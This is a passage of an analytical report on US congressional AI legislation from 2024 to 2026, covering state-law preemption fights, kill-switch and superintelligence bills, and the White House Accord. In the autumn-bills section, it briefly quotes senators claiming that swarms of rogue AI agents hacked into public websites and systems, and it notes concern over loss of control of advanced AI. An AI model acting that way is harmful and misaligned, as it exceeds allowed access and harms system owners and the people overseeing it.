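- The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, 2024, and the House Science Committee followed in September. Axios (2024) reported that it was ready for a vote in both chambers.
- In December the House task force recommended making the resource permanent, according to a statement from Beyer carried by Barnabi, in *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*.
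- The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, because unfinished bills do not carry over to the next one.
- Beyer and Obernolte introduced it again in March 2025. Two months later, no committee had taken it up.
- On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the new version by 29 votes to 0.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the bill's latest status as "Passed by Full Committee." The bill took 21 months to get back to this stage in the House.

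Beyer attributed the lack of progress in early 2025 to Congress being busy with government funding and President Trump's budget bill. Disagreement about AI doesn't explain this delay well, since nobody on the committee voted against the bill.

In the meantime, Congress kept the pilot for the roadmap's most popular research project going with relatively little money. The fiscal 2026 spending package contained $30 million for it, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is about a tenth of 1 percent of the $32 billion a year in the Senate roadmap, but the comparison overstates the shortfall because the larger figure covers AI spending across the government.

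In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan measures based on the task force's work. Obernolte's separate 2026 draft with Representative Lori Trahan would also make the research resource permanent, but it would tie that uncontroversial proposal to a much more contentious one, preempting many state AI laws.

#### How members reached agreement

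Most of the AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would fund training, support research or create voluntary standards. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that nearly all passed unanimously, but it also described a disagreement that never came to a vote. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use to cover their effects on nearby communities. She said she didn't offer her amendment because the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, replied that he welcomed debate but that members should not assume he would take up every idea.

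The final vote was 34 to 1, which on its own suggests hardly any dispute. The two reports need the same caution. Their recommendations are good evidence of what members could agree on, but a missing proposal may have had no support at all or strong support from half the group.

Agreement did lead to a binding law on sexually explicit deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. The Senate roadmap had supported considering legislation against sharing intimate images without consent, and the House report had stressed the growing problem of deepfakes. The act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated in January 2026.

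## The bills and votes of 2025 and 2026

The House task force had declined to take a side on preemption. Five months later, on May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Shapero's *What to know about the GOP push to ban state AI laws* explained that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws they had already passed. States could keep laws that made AI easier to adopt, for example by speeding up permits.

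Shapero expected an "uphill battle in the Senate" because of its procedural rules and possible Republican resistance. She was right about the resistance, but the rules were less of an obstacle than she expected because the parliamentarian let a revised version stay in the bill.

### From a ban to a condition on funding

The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, released that revised version on June 5. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the revision tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet access. In principle, a state could now turn down the money and keep its laws. The funding also linked the provision to the budget, as reconciliation requires.

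Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, still opposed the pause. On June 29 she announced a deal with Cruz that cut it to five years. The Hill reported that the new text exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness.

R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal as a major compromise that made the exemptions clearer, but opponents thought they were still far from clear. According to Axios (2025), states would have to prove that the exempted laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A child-safety law on the exempt list could therefore lose its protection if a company persuaded a court that it was too burdensome.

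Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" in the committee's release *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Another committee release predicted that tech companies would use the test to challenge nearly every consumer protection, privacy or child-safety law. "Nearly every" was an opponent's forecast, but the worry was reasonable because almost any safety rule burdens the company that has to follow it, and the word "undue" left a lot for judges to decide.

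Blackburn pulled out of the deal on the night of June 30. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she thanked Cruz for trying to find language that let states protect their citizens, but she no longer accepted the wording. In her earlier statement announcing the deal, she said Congress had "proven incapable" of protecting people from big tech companies and that she hoped to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law.

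### The 99 to 1 vote

Blackburn then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, during a voting session that lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. The House accepted the Senate's version of the budget bill 218 to 214 two days later, and Trump signed it on July 4.

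Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, although he hadn't given up on the idea. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from losing a recorded vote on a provision that critics said would hurt children. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, read too much into the vote when he told CNN (2025) that it sent "a clear message" that Congress would not sell out children and communities to big tech companies.

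The real margin may have been much smaller. The Hill had named two other Republican senators with concerns, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Blackburn was the third, which left them one short of the number needed to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, so this count is only a rough guide.

Shapero and Nazzaro wrote a year later that the Senate "came close to passing a moratorium." That description is defensible despite the 99 to 1 vote to remove it, because the House had passed a version, the parliamentarian had allowed one, and the two main Republican negotiators had a deal until the night before the vote. The senators were voting on whether to remove one text, so we can't tell from the result how many would have voted for a five-year pause with better exemptions, or for preemption alongside federal safety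 rules.

### One national rule or many state laws

Jay Obernolte argued for a national rule on practical grounds when a House committee considered the moratorium. Shapero quoted his warning that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures and that companies could face "50 different states going 50 different directions."

His number overstates the problem, since most bills never become law. Reason reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force that July. But the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because one strict law in California could matter more than dozens of minor ones elsewhere.

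In *Trump calls on Congress to rein in state AI regulations*, Shapero quoted Trump's November 2025 warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." He gave no evidence that state laws were slowing American companies. In the same post he said that investment in AI was helping to make the US economy the "HOTTEST" in the world.

Supporters of state laws pointed out that Congress had no comprehensive law to replace them. The ACLU warned that the moratorium would weaken state protections against AI that discriminates in housing, credit, education and employment. Democrats sponsoring a later bill on the subject made a similar point in an announcement from Sen. Murphy's office, saying states should not "be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime."

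The states' defenders had the stronger argument in 2025, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Their objection is weaker against a bill that adds federal rules. The question then is whether those rules are strong enough, which Democrats and safety advocates disagreed about in 2026.

### The defense bill

Trump suggested setting his national standard through either a provision in the annual defense bill or a separate law. Shapero reported that he did so a day after Punchbowl News revealed that House Republican leaders were considering the defense bill provision. Hawley said the provision "shows what money can do." Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a "poison pill" and vowed to block it.

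Members had very little information about the preemption proposal. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that neither the House nor the Senate version of the defense bill contained preemption. He added, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had not released a text or said how long the measure would last. Without a text, we can't tell exactly what the measure's opponents were opposing.

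On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting the provision in the defense bill, saying it "wasn't the best place" and that Republicans were looking at others. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated this as a defeat for a coalition of tech companies backed by the White House's AI chief.

Scalise's explanation isn't very convincing. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). The defense bill enacted that same December had a title devoted to AI and other emerging technologies. A likelier reason is the fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors, which Broadband Breakfast reported in *Scalise* (2025).

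Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws later that month. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress. Senators Chris Murphy and Schatz introduced a bill to reverse the order, and Ted Lieu was among the sponsors of the House version. Lieu was open to preemption with a federal standard, so his opposition to the order shows that a member who votes against one kind of preemption may support another.

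### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page outline of what it wanted in a federal AI law. Shapero and Nazzaro reported in *White House releases AI policy wishlist for Congress* that the outline had seven priorities, including free speech, faster construction of AI infrastructure and children's safety online. Under the outline, federal law would override conflicting state laws.

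Combining child safety and preemption in one package made some political sense because it could appeal to members who wanted federal protections before giving up state ones. Blackburn's deal had tried to preserve state child-safety laws, whereas the framework asked Congress to build on federal ones.

But the pairing also joined two subjects that had deadlocked Congress for years. The framework called for "commercially reasonable" ways to check users' ages, and Shapero and Nazzaro described age checks as another divisive issue. A combined bill gives the two sides something to trade, but opponents of either half could oppose the whole bill.

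### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Obernolte tried a different trade, offering federal safety rules for the largest AI developers in return for preemption. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Shapero and Nazzaro, it would:

- override state regulation of AI model development for three years
- require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they evaluate and manage "catastrophic risks"
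- require labs to report certain safety incidents to CAISI, including those posing an "imminent risk of death or serious injury"
- write CAISI into law and have it license independent organizations to audit the labs' compliance

The draft's preemption was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws that apply to everyone, and common law remedies, such as negligence suits. For example, a state could still punish an employer whose hiring software discriminated. A law aimed at developers, such as California's S.B. 53, would be at much greater risk of preemption.

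Tech Times' headline, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), is therefore too broad. Still, development and use could be hard to separate. A state rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm concerns how a product behaves once people use it, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

Tech Times reported that labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained instead that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." Dropping preemption might have satisfied some of these critics, but it would also have removed much of Republicans' reason to accept the rest.

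Obernolte and Trahan had said the draft was not a "final product," but the bill they had introduced by mid-September still included the three years of preemption. Trahan said it should "just be the start," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, even though some Democrats disliked the preemption.

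### The bills of autumn 2026

Pressure on Congress rose in September, when current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

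Several members already had bills to offer. These four were far apart on what companies would have to do:

| Sponsors | Main requirement | Who would be in charge | Progress in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | A federal program to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Energy Department | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
| John Kennedy (R-La.) | A "kill switch" in advanced models sold in the US | The companies | Rand Paul blocked it on September 16 |
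| Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | A "kill switch" in powerful frontier models | The companies, with Homeland Security able to order a shutdown | Lieu sought support |
| Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Greg Casar (D-Texas) | A ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, then approval before deployment | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Sponsors unveiled it on September 23 |

#### Testing and liability

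Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally, and he wanted "a little more process around it." He and Blumenthal were more urgent in their letter to congressional leaders, writing that swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

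At a hearing on September 30, Hawley also promised legislation to make tech companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

#### Kill switches

Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes their exchange. Paul thought the requirement was open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

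Paul's example is somewhat unfair. Kennedy's bill applied to advanced models and left the switch with their developers, so a doctor would not have to build anything. But if a developer shut down a model, every medical tool that relied on it could stop working too, and Paul reasonably argued that Congress should think about that first. A switch would also do little about open models that people had already downloaded.

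Lieu and Moran's bill would go further by letting the government order a shutdown. That would make it more useful if a company is slow to act or doesn't want to lose money, but it would also give Homeland Security a great deal of power over private companies.

#### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar wanted the most drastic measures. Violations of their bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). They also wanted the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

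The ban is broader than its name suggests. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore reach artificial general intelligence, which several leading companies are openly trying to build. Cappelletti described superintelligence under the bill more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

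A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind were among the employees who endorsed the bill. Their support shows that some people building these systems are very worried, but Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in Congress.

#### Why members said nothing would pass

House Speaker Mike Johnson didn't think the government needed to act. He told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on developing AI would make the country lose its lead over China. Trump called the warnings a "hoax." Tillis rejected that word but still wanted regulation to begin with the industry.

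Other members said time was short. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, also cited other priorities. Rick Scott of Florida listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible" and that the weeks after the election looked little better.

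The calendar limited what Congress could do, but congressional leaders help set it. Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained the delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

Disagreement over substance was at least as serious a problem. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz was also involved. Cruz said the question was whether they could get bipartisan agreement. Cantwell, who was outside those talks, wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

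Some negotiators were considering a much stronger standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models. The Senate draft would give Democrats more in exchange for preemption than the House draft did, but it would be hard to reconcile with Johnson's view that companies could regulate themselves.

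### The White House Accord

The White House chose voluntary commitments, and on September 29, 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later, on January 31, 2027.

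The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law simply by abandoning one. Congress didn't vote on the Accord, and it doesn't override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan also wanted outside audits, but their draft would have written the audits into law and had CAISI license the auditors.

Neither the Obernolte-Trahan bill nor any of the four autumn bills appears to have had a floor vote by early December 2026. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that any of them Congress doesn't pass will expire in January, when Democrats are set to take control of both chambers.
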